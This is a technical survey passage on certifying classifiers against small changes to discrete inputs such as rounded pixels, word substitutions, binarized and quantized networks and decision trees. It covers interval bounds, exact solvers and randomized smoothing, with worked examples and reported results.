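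Evenly spaced levels might be a poor choice. If one class of one-pixel images clusters near 0.6 and another near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 merges them. Chen and colleagues therefore also fitted the allowed values, or codes, to the data. One procedure takes the most common pixel colour as a code, discards all pixels within a set distance of it, and repeats. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 300 such codes had 7.6% accuracy under attack.

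Their theory describes when codes of this kind do work. Suppose the pixels cluster around a few true colours at least Γ apart, and natural variation moves a pixel by at most Γ/8. Suppose the fitted codes are within ν of the true colours, where ν is less than Γ/16, and the attacker moves each pixel by at most 5ν. An attacked pixel is then at most Γ/8 + 5ν + ν from its own code, which is less than Γ/2. By the same arithmetic, it is more than Γ/2 from every other code, so no pixel changes code. The network then only has to tolerate codes that are off by ν, although the attacker can move pixels by up to 5ν.

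CIFAR-10 colours don't form such clusters. An attacker can reach about 300²⁷⁶ different roundings of the median CIFAR-10 image, but can change the codes of only 47 of the 784 pixels in the median MNIST image. Using more codes preserves accuracy but puts the edges closer together, while using fewer merges images from different classes. This evidence comes from existing networks and datasets, so it doesn't prove that rounding must fail on photographs.

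An image can still be certified when only a few of its pixels can move. Chen and colleagues list the codes that each pixel can reach and run the network on every combination. With two codes and j movable pixels there are 2ʲ combinations, and the image is certified if the network labels all of them correctly. At ε = 0.1 this certified 96.43% of MNIST test images. Another 1.3% had too many combinations to check (more than 2³⁰), so the true robust accuracy is at most 97.73%. The certified share fell to 24.96% at ε = 0.2 and 4.31% at ε = 0.3, almost entirely because the combinations became too numerous. Accuracy under attack at ε = 0.3 was still about 97%, so the true robust accuracy there could be anywhere from about 4% to 97%.

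### Adding noise before rounding

A small increase is enough to change the rounded value of an entry just below a cell edge. If random noise is added before rounding, the probability of each rounded value changes gradually instead. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes a defence that adds a random value to every pixel and treats pixels near intensity thresholds specially. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, derived a certificate for noise followed by rounding. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel, replaces the pixel with the nearest of k colours, and passes the result to an existing classifier.

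The proof measures how different two random outputs are by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) ln(P(u)/Q(u)),

where P and Q are the probabilities of each rounded image u for the original and the attacked input. D is zero when the two distributions are the same.

The derivation starts with the noise alone. Shifting a Gaussian variable by δ produces a divergence of δ²/(2σ²). Divergences of independent entries add, so an attack that changes d entries by at most ε each produces a total divergence of at most dε²/(2σ²).

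Rounding can't increase the divergence, because processing two random outputs in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. Often it reduces the divergence considerably. With σ = 32, ε = 8 and a single edge at 128, noise alone gives a divergence of 0.031 per entry. If the attack moves an entry from 124 to 132, the noisy entry is above the edge 45% of the time before the attack and 55% after it, which gives a divergence of 0.020 after rounding. An entry that moves from 32 to 40 rarely crosses the edge in either case, so its divergence is only about 0.0006.

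Zhang and Liang add up the worst divergence of each pixel. They usually pick the k colours from noisy samples of the image, which the attacker can influence, so they add a term sqε²/(2τ²) for s sampled pixels with q colour channels and sampling noise τ. This term is zero if the colours are fixed in advance. To find the worst shift of a colour pixel, they check only the eight extreme combinations of its three channels. This is an approximation for small ε, so the computed bound is not strictly sound.

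The last step turns the divergence into votes. Let m be the margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of its closest rival. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that the attack changes m by at most √(2D). The correct class therefore keeps its lead if

D < m²/2.

If the classifier picks the correct class 90% of the time and the closest rival 5%, m is 0.85 and D may be as large as 0.36. Even if it always picks the correct class, D can be at most 0.5. On MNIST, with σ = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, the bound for noise alone is 784 × 0.01/0.045, or about 174, so it certifies nothing. Rounding must remove nearly all of that 174 for the certificate to be useful.

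Part of the difficulty is that the inequality is loose. For noise alone, the condition gives an ℓ2 radius of σm, which cannot exceed σ. With two classes and a vote share of 0.95, this radius is 0.9σ, whereas the tight formula of Cohen and colleagues gives 1.645σ. Their formula also applies to noise followed by rounding to fixed colours, because the rounding can be treated as part of the base classifier.

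On MNIST, Zhang and Liang's method with two colours kept 94.4% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the bare network. They shrank the image first to get better certificates, since fewer pixels mean fewer divergences to add. Certified accuracy was then higher than the bare network's accuracy under attack at every ε they tested. Without the shrinking, certified accuracy fell but accuracy under attack rose, so much of the gap between the two must come from the proof's bound being loose.

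The ImageNet experiments used 1,000 images, five colours per image and σ = 32. The attack used a smooth version of the method and averaged 100 random gradients at each step.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, ε = 1 level | ε = 2 levels | ε = 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits per colour | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
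| Noise, then rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Most of the protection at ε = 1 came from the noise, but rounding after the noise helped considerably against larger changes. The certificates were much weaker, covering only changes of less than 0.1 levels, so they guarantee nothing for stored 8-bit images.

### Moving the cell edges at random

Other researchers worked on the same gap between proof and experiment. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) gives a lower bound on accuracy for networks with injected noise and reports much higher accuracy under attack than the bound guarantees. In *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized discretization*, Vijitbenjaronk (2019) randomly rounded inputs to a small set of points and obtained a guarantee that depends less on the number of input entries.

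Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, randomize the cell edges instead of the pixels. In the simplest version, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each entry gets a split point drawn evenly between 0 and 2λ, with λ at least 0.5. The method replaces the entry with the middle of the piece that contains it. (If the split point is above 1, the entry becomes 0.5 and carries no information.)

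When an attack moves entry i by δᵢ, the entry's rounded value changes only if the split point lies between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that any rounded value changes is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), where the ℓ1 distance ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes. No class's vote share can change by more than that, so the winner stays ahead if the ℓ1 distance is less than λ times the gap between the two largest shares. With λ = 2 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 1.6, which covers turning one entry from black to white and changing others by less than 0.6 in total.

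This argument does not require the split points to be independent, so a single random number can shift them all together. On 8-bit images, that number takes few enough values for the method to try them all, so the certificate involves no sampling error. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 4 was 36%, compared with 27% for the best earlier method, which added uniform noise.

A radius of 4 allows a total change of 1,020 levels. Changing all 3,072 entries by one level each makes a total change about three times as large, so the certificate does not cover the attack that rounding was originally meant to stop.

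## Exact checks on finite inputs

Chen and colleagues certified rounded digit images by running the network on every image an attacker could produce. The same check is exact for any discrete input, because its perturbation set is finite, but there are usually too many inputs to test. Most research in this area is therefore on ways to avoid testing them one by one.

### How fast the perturbation set grows

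A black-and-white MNIST digit has 784 binary pixels, so it has 784 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, 784 × 783/2 = 306,936 at distance 2, about 80 million at distance 3 and about 15.6 billion at distance 4. A computer that classifies 100,000 images a second would need three seconds to check every neighbour up to distance 2, 13 minutes up to distance 3 and nearly two days up to distance 4. Lee and colleagues stopped at distance 2 when they used such a search to test a smoothing certificate.

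Restricting the allowed edits makes the search feasible for short texts. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, let an attacker replace each character with that of a neighbouring key on the keyboard. For their sentences from film reviews, the search needed at most 206 runs of the network per sentence for one typo, 21,116 for two and 1,436,026 for three.

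Exhaustive search is worth the effort because it can find errors that an attack misses. A network trained on attacked sentences kept 74.9% accuracy when an attack called HotFlip could make up to three typos, but exhaustive search showed that its true robust accuracy was 25.8%. In one case, HotFlip found no successful change, although replacing "seen" with "sern" switched the network's prediction for a review from negative to positive.

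Longer texts have too many variants to check them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar word, which gives the median review in the IMDB dataset 10³¹ variants.

### A box around the allowed words

Giving all interchangeable words the same code, the textual equivalent of rounding, would merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues found that chains of similar words run through much of the vocabulary, so 19,122 of 50,000 words would end up with the same code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

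Interval bound propagation works on the vectors that a network receives as words. For each word, the method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of all allowed substitutes. It then passes the boxes through the network layer by layer.

Suppose that "good" may become "fine" and "film" may become "movie". Let the word vectors be (2, 1) for "good", (1, 2) for "fine", (0, 1) for "film" and (1, 0) for "movie". Both coordinates of the first word then range from 1 to 2, and both coordinates of the second from 0 to 1. A toy network adds the two vectors to get (s, t) and computes

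u = max(0, s + t − 1), v = max(0, s − t), score = u − v/4

A positive score means a positive review. Adding the boxes puts s and t between 1 and 3, so u is between 1 and 5, v is between 0 and 2, and the score is between 0.5 and 5. The lower bound is positive, so the certificate covers all four texts.

The lowest actual score among the four texts is 2.5, for "good movie". The bound is lower because the boxes also contain points such as (1, 1) that are not the vector of any word, and because the method treats u and v as independent. But the interval calculation takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network, while enumeration takes about 10¹⁹ runs for 20 words with nine options each.

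Text models also contain operations that earlier work on images had not needed to bound. Some multiply two numbers that are each known only to lie within a range, so the product lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of the ranges' endpoints. Attention layers turn scores into shares that add up to 1, and a word's share is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and all the others are at the bottom of theirs.

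The bounds are useful only for networks trained with them. Jia and colleagues added the worst score in the box to the training objective. They also let the network rearrange the word vectors before drawing the boxes, so that similar words would fill their box more tightly. Without the rearrangement, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the reviews they used for tuning.

With this method, a small convolutional network reached 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. A genetic search for harmful substitutions reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so the certified figure is close to the network's true robust accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%. When the same network was trained in the ordinary way, its certified accuracy was 0.1%. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

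### Limiting the number of substitutions

Boxes let every word change at once, so they are much too loose when the attacker can make only two or three typos. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found a tighter shape.

The list of vectors x₀ represents the original text, and a₁, a₂, ... are the changes that single substitutions make to it. Two substitutions at different positions produce x₀ + a₁ + a₂, which is halfway between x₀ + 2a₁ and x₀ + 2a₂. Similarly, a text with δ substitutions is the average of δ points of the form x₀ + δaᵢ. All texts with up to δ substitutions therefore lie inside the shape whose corners are x₀ and the points x₀ + δaᵢ.

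A linear function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners of the shape, so the method runs the first layer on each corner, records every neuron's range, and propagates ordinary intervals through the remaining layers. A sentence with 206 possible typos needs 207 runs of the first layer for any δ. However, the corners can overstate the effect of typos, and at δ = 3 the shape includes a point where a single typo has three times its real effect.

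A network trained with these bounds had 73.1% accuracy on the film-review sentences, both under HotFlip and in the exhaustive search over three typos. The network trained on attacks had 25.8%. On unaltered sentences, the network trained with the bounds had 74.2% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network.

Both papers cover only substitutions and used shallow networks. Depth is a problem because every layer loosens the intervals it receives. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval bounds on BERT, a much deeper language model, and got no usable result. Its own method does not have this limitation and certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

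### A neuron that only counts

Another way to avoid enumeration is to simplify the network until a logical solver can handle it. In a binarized network, every weight is −1 or 1 (or 0 where there is no connection) and every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1, so each hidden neuron's computation reduces to counting.

For example, a neuron with binary inputs a, b and c might output 1 when a − b + c ≥ 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 2, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least two of these three statements are true: a is 1, b is 0, c is 1. The same method works for any neuron with weights of 1 and −1. Inputs with weight 1 count when they are on, inputs with weight −1 count when they are off, and each negative weight raises the required count by one.

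The whole network becomes a list of such counting constraints. To check a prediction, one adds the limits on the pixels and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. A satisfiability (SAT) solver then searches for values that meet all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe a successful attack, and if it proves that none exist, the prediction is certified. Given enough time, the solver always reaches one of these two results, so the method is exact.

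*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents EEV, a system built on this principle. Standard SAT solvers don't handle counting directly, so earlier researchers had translated each neuron into many simpler conditions. EEV's solver instead keeps a running count for each neuron. In the example, it can set the output to 1 as soon as two statements are true, and to 0 as soon as two are false. It can also work backwards. If the output is 1 and one statement is false, the other two must be true. This change alone made verification more than 100 times faster.

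### Rounding the input to shrink the problem

Pixels can take many values, and encoding their arithmetic for a SAT solver takes a lot of computation. EEV first rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of a step s, which Jia and Rinard set to 2ε when the attacker can change each pixel by up to ε. The reachable values of a pixel then span exactly one step, so apart from ties it can take at most two rounded values, and one yes/no variable describes it. If pixels kept their usual 256 levels, a mid-grey pixel would need about 150 variables at ε = 0.3.

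Steps this wide almost never certify an image by themselves, but they leave the solver fewer cases to check. Jia and Rinard found that the choice of step did not noticeably affect test accuracy.

They also trained the networks to be easy to verify. They set most weights to zero and spread the zeros over all layers. This reduced the mean solving time for a small MNIST network to 0.002 seconds, from 756 seconds with an earlier method that set a similar share of weights to zero but kept the first layers dense. They also penalized neurons that need a high count. On a larger network, this penalty lowered the mean solving time from about 40 minutes to 0.005 seconds, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.9% to 96.3%.

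The table compares EEV with an exact verifier for real-valued networks of the same architecture. The real-valued verifier ran on the first 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

| Images and largest change per entry | Certified accuracy, binarized | Certified accuracy, real-valued | Mean time per image, binarized | Mean time per image, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 of the range | 91.7% | 95.6% | 0.11 s | 157 s |
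| MNIST, 0.3 of the range | 77.6% | 59.6% | 0.12 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | 30.5% | 41.4% | 0.18 s | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 22.6% | 19.8% | 0.18 s | 422 s |

Across all the architectures and settings, EEV was between 338 and 2,441 times faster. Much of its clear win on MNIST at 0.3 is due to the time limit, because the other verifier left 24.1% of those images undecided. On CIFAR-10 the guarantees are modest, since the binarized network trained for changes of 8 levels classifies only 35% of unaltered photographs correctly. But the network is large by the standards of exact verification, with about 62,000 neurons in its four convolutional and two hidden fully connected layers for a CIFAR-10 image.

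### Integer programming for binarized networks

SAT solvers suit limits on how much an attack can change each pixel, while integer programming adapts more easily to other kinds of limit. Integer programming maximizes a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here the expression is the lead of a wrong class over the right one. If the maximum is zero or less, no attack exists within the limits.

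Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022) showed in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks* that a simple formulation works on small problems, including partly binarized networks. For digits reduced to black and white, they certified 88.2% of test images at ε = 0.1 and 61.8% at ε = 0.3, with a mean time of about 0.2 seconds.

Larger changes are harder for the solver. It first lets the on/off variables take fractional values, which quickly gives an upper bound on the attacker's success, and then splits the problem into cases until the bound is tight enough. For binarized networks, the first bound is loose, so the number of cases grows very quickly.

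Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, improve the integer programming approach in two ways. Earlier formulations solved a separate problem for each of the nine wrong digits, whereas theirs makes the choice of wrong digit a variable. They also derive extra constraints layer by layer before the main search. Because first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1, changing the pixels by a total of ε moves a neuron's weighted sum by at most ε. A neuron whose sum is further than that from its threshold cannot switch, so the solver can treat it as a constant. Fixing neurons in one layer often fixes neurons in the next. For the remaining neurons, the method looks for pairs of states that cannot occur together, such as two neurons both being on.

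The experiments covered nine fully connected MNIST networks, with ten digits per network and a limit of one hour per attempt. An ℓ1 distance limited the attacker's changes. On the largest network, the average certified change rose from 0.64 with separate problems to 2.17 with a single problem and 3.88 with the extra constraints. A change of 3.88 is almost enough to turn four pixels from black to white. Over 445 test problems, the extra constraints reduced the typical solving time from 212 to 26 seconds.

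That largest network has 1,100 hidden neurons, far fewer than EEV's. But Kim and Luedtke trained their networks without trying to make them easier to verify, and they verified a different kind of change. EEV's speed depends on choosing the network as well as the solver, so it helps little when someone has to certify an existing model.

### Networks that run on small integers

Most compressed networks in use keep more than one bit per number. A quantized network typically stores its weights and intermediate results as 8-bit integers, which saves memory and energy on phones and in cars. Developers often train it with real-valued weights and then round them. A certificate for the original network may not hold for the rounded one, because rounding the weights changes the function.

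Suppose the original classifier computes the score 0.62x − 0.38y. For x = 1 and any y between 0.6 and 1.2, the score is at least 0.164, so the prediction at y = 0.9 is certified over that range. Rounding both weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 changes the score to 0.5x − 0.5y. This score is still positive at y = 0.9, so a test on unaltered inputs would not detect the problem, but at y = 1.2 it is −0.1 and the prediction changes. According to *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner demonstrated in 2020 that verified networks can become vulnerable in this way.

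The remedy is to verify the integer network itself. Lechner and colleagues extend interval bounds to its arithmetic. After each weighted sum, the network rescales the result, rounds it down and caps values too large to store. None of these steps can reverse the order of two numbers, so applying them to both ends of the interval gives the output's bounds. If a sum lies between 13 and 22 and the layer divides by 4 and rounds down, the output lies between 3 and 5.

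When the bounds are inconclusive, the method searches the box for an attack. If it finds none, it cuts the box in half along its widest side and repeats the procedure on both halves. An integer network has finitely many inputs, so the halving ends, at the latest when each box contains a single input. The procedure is therefore exact given unlimited time. It runs entirely on graphics processors, which earlier solvers for quantized networks could not use.

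Lechner and colleagues limited the check to 20 seconds per image. An 8-bit MNIST network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers reached a certified accuracy of 95.6% for changes of up to 4 levels per pixel. The best earlier result, from a solver working on a smaller network, was 53%. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, certified accuracy rose from 36% to 59.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from training with the bounds. On MNIST, the halving step reduced the share of undecided images only from 3.51% to 3.47%.

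The method failed on CIFAR-10. One network classified 83.1% of unaltered photographs correctly but had no certificates, even for changes of one level. Another had 34.1% certified accuracy at one level but only 39.6% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to the limited range of the integers. During training, the interval ends of many neurons hit the smallest or largest storable value, where the training signal vanishes. Larger networks had the same problem.

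### Decision trees

A decision tree tests individual features one at a time and follows the results to a leaf, which holds the prediction. This structure is simple enough that we can compute a smoothed classifier's vote share exactly, without drawing random copies of the input.

Suppose a spam filter is a decision tree that checks a message for "free" and then, if that word is absent, for "prize". It marks the message as spam if it finds either word. The input has one bit for each word, and smoothing flips each bit with probability 0.1. For a message that contains both words, the calculation starts at the bottom of the tree, where the "prize" check leads to "spam" with probability 0.9. The "free" check leads to "spam" with probability 0.9 and to the "prize" check with probability 0.1, so the vote share for spam is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

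Lee and colleagues extended this calculation to find the worst attack. For every node and every number r of changed bits, their algorithm computes the lowest vote share that an attacker can achieve below that node. The attacker can leave the node's own bit alone and divide r changes between the two branches, or change that bit and divide the remaining r − 1. The algorithm works up the tree and stores each result (dynamic programming), so it does not have to list the combinations. In the example, one change leaves a vote share of 0.91, whichever word the attacker removes. Removing both words leaves 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the certified radius is exactly 1.

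Each feature may appear only once in the whole tree, because otherwise a single changed bit could affect both branches and the attacker's budget would no longer divide between them. Lee and colleagues tested one such tree on a chemical dataset that describes each molecule with 1,024 bits. In an ordinary tree, changing one bit could always change the prediction completely, while the smoothed tree was consistently more robust.

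Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, handle many trees at once by restricting each to a stump, a tree with a single question, such as whether income exceeds some amount. The ensemble averages the stumps' answers. Several stumps can use the same feature, because the method first merges all stumps that share one. The noise on different features is independent, so the merged scores are independent too.

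Suppose a loan application needs at least two points to be approved. With noise, income adds two points with probability 0.9, savings one point with probability 0.8, and length of employment one point with probability 0.7. The algorithm goes through the features in turn and updates the probability of each possible total. After income, the total is 0 with probability 0.1 and 2 with probability 0.9. After all three features, it is at least 2 with probability 0.956. For Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.85.

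Horváth and colleagues round each stump's output to one of about 100 values when they build the ensemble, which keeps the table of totals small. Certifying an ensemble of more than 500 stumps on about 2,000 images of the digits 2 and 6 took 1.2 seconds in total.

The method also covers categorical features, without adding noise to them. It calculates how many points the attacker could remove by changing each category, adds up the largest of these losses and raises the pass mark accordingly. If changing one category can take one point from the applicant, the numerical features must supply three points, which they do with probability 0.846. The certificate then covers any change to that category together with numerical changes of up to about 0.51.

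The formula uses only the vote share and nothing else about the stumps, so this radius may be inexact even when the vote share is exact. Lee and colleagues found a large difference on the chemical dataset. The bound that follows from the original vote share alone was lower than the worst vote share their tree search found, by an average of 0.358 for one changed bit and 0.402 for two.

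## Certificates from randomly replacing input values

The tree search of Lee and colleagues works only for decision trees. They also derived a certificate that needs only the vote share and works for any base classifier, including large neural networks. It covers attacks within a limited Hamming distance, meaning attacks that change a limited number of entries by any amount.

This kind of smoothing replaces input values at random instead of adding Gaussian noise. Each entry of the input has one of K + 1 possible values. In a random copy, each entry independently keeps its value with probability α and switches to each of the K other values with probability β = (1 − α)/K. For bits, K is 1 and the noise flips each bit with probability 1 − α.

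### The worst classifier with a given vote share

Suppose an attacker replaces x with x′, which differs from x in r entries. Write P(z) and Q(z) for the probabilities that the noise produces the copy z from x and from x′, respectively. Let h(z), a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that a base classifier votes for the winning class when it receives z. The lowest vote share that this class could have at x′ is

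ρ(p) = minimum of Σ h(z)Q(z) over all h with Σ h(z)P(z) = p

The actual base classifier is one of the candidates because it has vote share p at x, so its vote share at x′ is at least ρ(p). If ρ(p) is above one half, the class keeps its majority at x′.

Even a digit of 784 black or white pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible copies, far too many to treat separately. But copies with the same ratio P(z)/Q(z) are interchangeable here, and there are few different ratios. Suppose the noise flips each bit with probability 0.2 and the attacker changes one bit from 0 to 1. The other bits behave in the same way for x and x′, so their probabilities cancel and only the changed bit affects the ratio. That leaves two likelihood-ratio regions:

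| Changed bit in the random copy | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 |

Let the vote share at x be 0.95. The worst base classifier votes for the class on 95% of the copies of x but on as few copies of x′ as possible. It therefore starts with the first region, where copies are more likely to come from x than from x′. Voting for the class on that whole region contributes 0.8 to the vote share at x and only 0.2 at x′. The remaining 0.15 must come from the second region, where each copy is four times as likely to come from x′ as from x, so it adds 0.6 at x′, for a total of 0.8. No base classifier with a vote share of 95% at x can fall below 80% after one flipped bit, so the certificate holds.

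The same calculation gives the vote share needed to certify one flip. After the first region, the class needs another 0.3 at x′ to reach one half, which uses 0.3/4 = 0.075 at x. The vote share at x must therefore exceed 0.875.

### Why greedy filling gives the exact minimum

In general, the copies fall into regions L₁, L₂, ..., Lₙ, each with a constant ratio ηᵢ = P(z)/Q(z), numbered from the largest ratio to the smallest. Spreading the votes evenly within a region leaves both vote shares unchanged, so the problem has only one unknown per region, the fraction of the region on which the classifier votes for the class. The greedy solution sets this fraction to 1 in L₁, then in L₂, and so on until the class's vote share under P reaches p. The fraction is usually below 1 in the last region needed to reach p, and it is 0 in the remaining regions.

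Any other choice leaves part of some region i unfilled while using votes from a region j with a smaller ratio. Move a small amount ε of the vote share at x from j to i. The total at x is still p, but the total at x′ falls by ε/ηⱼ − ε/ηᵢ, which is positive. Since this move improves every choice except the greedy one, the greedy one is the minimum. If the filling stops in region H, then

ρ(p) = Q(L₁) + ... + Q(L_{H−1}) + (p − P(L₁) − ... − P(L_{H−1}))/η_H

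This value never decreases as p grows, so an underestimate of the vote share still gives a valid, though possibly weaker, certificate. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity as cheaply as possible and may cut the last item to fit.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, solves the same problem. It applies to a tester who receives one random copy and must decide whether it came from x or from x′. The best test answers "x" when the copy's likelihood ratio is above some threshold. Among all tests that recognize copies of x equally often, this one makes the fewest mistakes on copies of x′. The vote share therefore drops most if the base classifier votes for the class exactly when the best test answers "x".

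*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses the same test to define privacy. The tester tries to tell from a noisy statistic whether a dataset includes a particular person's record. The trade-off function gives the lowest achievable rate of misses for each rate of false alarms. For certificates, a false alarm means answering "x′" for a copy of x, and ρ(p) is the value of the trade-off function at a false-alarm rate of 1 − p.

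### Several changed entries and larger sets of values

When the attacker changes two bits, a random copy can agree with x on both of them, on one or on neither. A copy of x falls in these three regions with probabilities 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and a copy of x′ with probabilities 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. Filling the first two regions uses 0.96 of the vote share at x and gives 0.36 at x′. The remaining 0.14 needed to reach 0.5 at x′ comes from the last region, where the ratio of the probability under x to that under x′ is 1/16, so it adds 0.00875 to the share needed at x. A certified radius of 2 therefore requires a vote share above 0.96875.

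For three bits, the first three of the four regions have total probability 0.992 at x and 0.488 at x′. The fourth region supplies the 0.012 needed to reach one half at x′ and adds 0.012/64 at x, so the vote share must exceed 0.9921875. Up to three flips, each extra flip reduces the permitted share of dissenting votes by a factor of four, from 12.5% to 3.1% to 0.8%. A fourth flip raises the required vote share only slightly, to 0.99275, because the total at x′ now reaches one half before the last region is needed.

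It makes no difference which entries the attacker changes or what the new values are, since the noise treats all entries and values alike. The required vote share depends only on α, K and r, and one table of thresholds works for every model and every input. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the size of each region that involves only the r changed positions. Let i be the number of these positions at which the copy differs from x, and j the number at which it differs from x′. The number of ways to fill the r positions is

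C(r, i) · C(i, r − j) · (K − 1)^(i+j−r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each of these fillings has probability α^(r−i)β^i from x and α^(r−j)β^j from x′, so the ratio is (α/β)^(j−i).

With more than two values, a copy can show x's value at the changed position, the attacker's value, or neither. For a colour value with 256 levels and α = 0.2, β is about 0.003. If one entry is changed, copies of x show x's value with probability 0.2, neither value with probability 0.797, and the attacker's value with probability 0.003. For copies of x′, the first and last probabilities are swapped. Votes from copies showing x's value can therefore add 0.2 to the vote share at x but only 0.003 at x′, while votes from copies showing neither value count equally at both. The required vote share is 0.5 + α − β, or about 0.697, and this formula holds for any α up to one half.

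For large K, similar reasoning gives an approximation for any r. The noise replaces all r changed entries with probability (1 − α)^r, and only the noisy copies where this happens are about equally likely from x and x′. The worst-case classifier gets its votes at x from the other copies first, so certifying a radius of r requires a vote share of about 1.5 − (1 − α)^r. Once (1 − α)^r falls below one half, the vote has to be almost unanimous. Chen and colleagues prove that as the number of values grows, the bound approaches the one for masking, which blanks out entries instead of replacing them.

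### In what sense the bound is tight

Like the formula of Cohen and colleagues, the bound is tight when the vote share p is all we know about the base classifier. The greedy solution is a base classifier with vote share p at x and ρ(p) at x′, so any larger guarantee would be false for that classifier. With two classes, the certified radius is tight in the same sense.

The bound can still be loose for a particular model. If the base classifier ignores the changed bit, its vote share stays at 95%, but the bound is still 80%. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that any two base classifiers with the same vote share at x have the same worst-case bound.

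The greedy solution may also need a kind of base classifier the user does not have. In the example with a vote share of 0.95, the worst classifier votes for the class on three quarters of the copies in the second region. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that such fractional votes arise because the likelihood ratio of discrete noise takes only a few values, with many copies tied at each. With Gaussian noise, a threshold on the ratio can match any vote share exactly.

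Most networks are deterministic, meaning they give a fixed answer for each copy, and taking this into account can improve the bound. Suppose the input has only two bits, the attacker changes one of them, and the vote share is at least 0.95. A deterministic classifier can then vote against the class only on the copy with both bits flipped, which has probability 0.04 from x and 0.16 from x′. Its vote share at x′ is therefore at least 0.84 instead of 0.80. Chen and colleagues compute the deterministic bound by dynamic programming, but the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and they use the fractional version in all their experiments. On images with hundreds of pixels, the fractional bound is nearly as good, because each copy has such a small probability that a deterministic classifier can come very close to the fractional solution.

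The certificate is also loose with more than two classes because it requires more than half of all votes, although a class can win with 45% if every other class has less. A tight bound would also use the other classes' vote shares, but Lee and colleagues consider it statistically hard to obtain for neural networks.

### The same votes under a Gaussian certificate

The formula of Cohen and colleagues also works for bits, since bits are numbers. It certifies robustness to r flips if σΦ⁻¹(p) is greater than √r, the ℓ2 length of such a change. Suppose the system rounds each noisy value to 0 or 1 before the base classifier receives it. A bit then flips when the noise carries it across the threshold of 0.5, which has probability 1 − Φ(0.5/σ). This probability is 0.2 when σ is about 0.594. At that σ, adding the noise and rounding is equivalent to the bit-flipping noise in the example, so both certificates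 apply to the same smoothed classifier and the same votes.

At a vote share of 0.95, the Gaussian radius is 0.594 × 1.645, or about 0.977. This is less than 1, so the Gaussian formula certifies no flips, while the discrete bound certifies one. At 0.97, the Gaussian radius is about 1.117, which certifies one flip, while the discrete bound certifies two.

Knowing the exact noise is not enough if the proof is loose. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, protect a learning algorithm against attackers who change training labels, and they smooth it by flipping labels at random. The mathematics is the same for any bits. Instead of counting regions, they use the KL divergence between the two noise distributions. If the noise flips each bit with probability q, their certificate covers r flips when

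r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

With q = 0.2 and p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.998, so this formula also narrowly fails to certify one flip. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) notes that general divergence-based certificates are not tight for most divergences.

The table shows the vote share that each proof requires when the noise flips bits with probability 0.2.

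| Flipped bits covered | Discrete bound | KL formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9501 | 0.9538 |
| 2 | 0.9688 | 0.9909 | 0.9914 |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 0.9983 | 0.9982 |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 0.9997 | 0.9996 |

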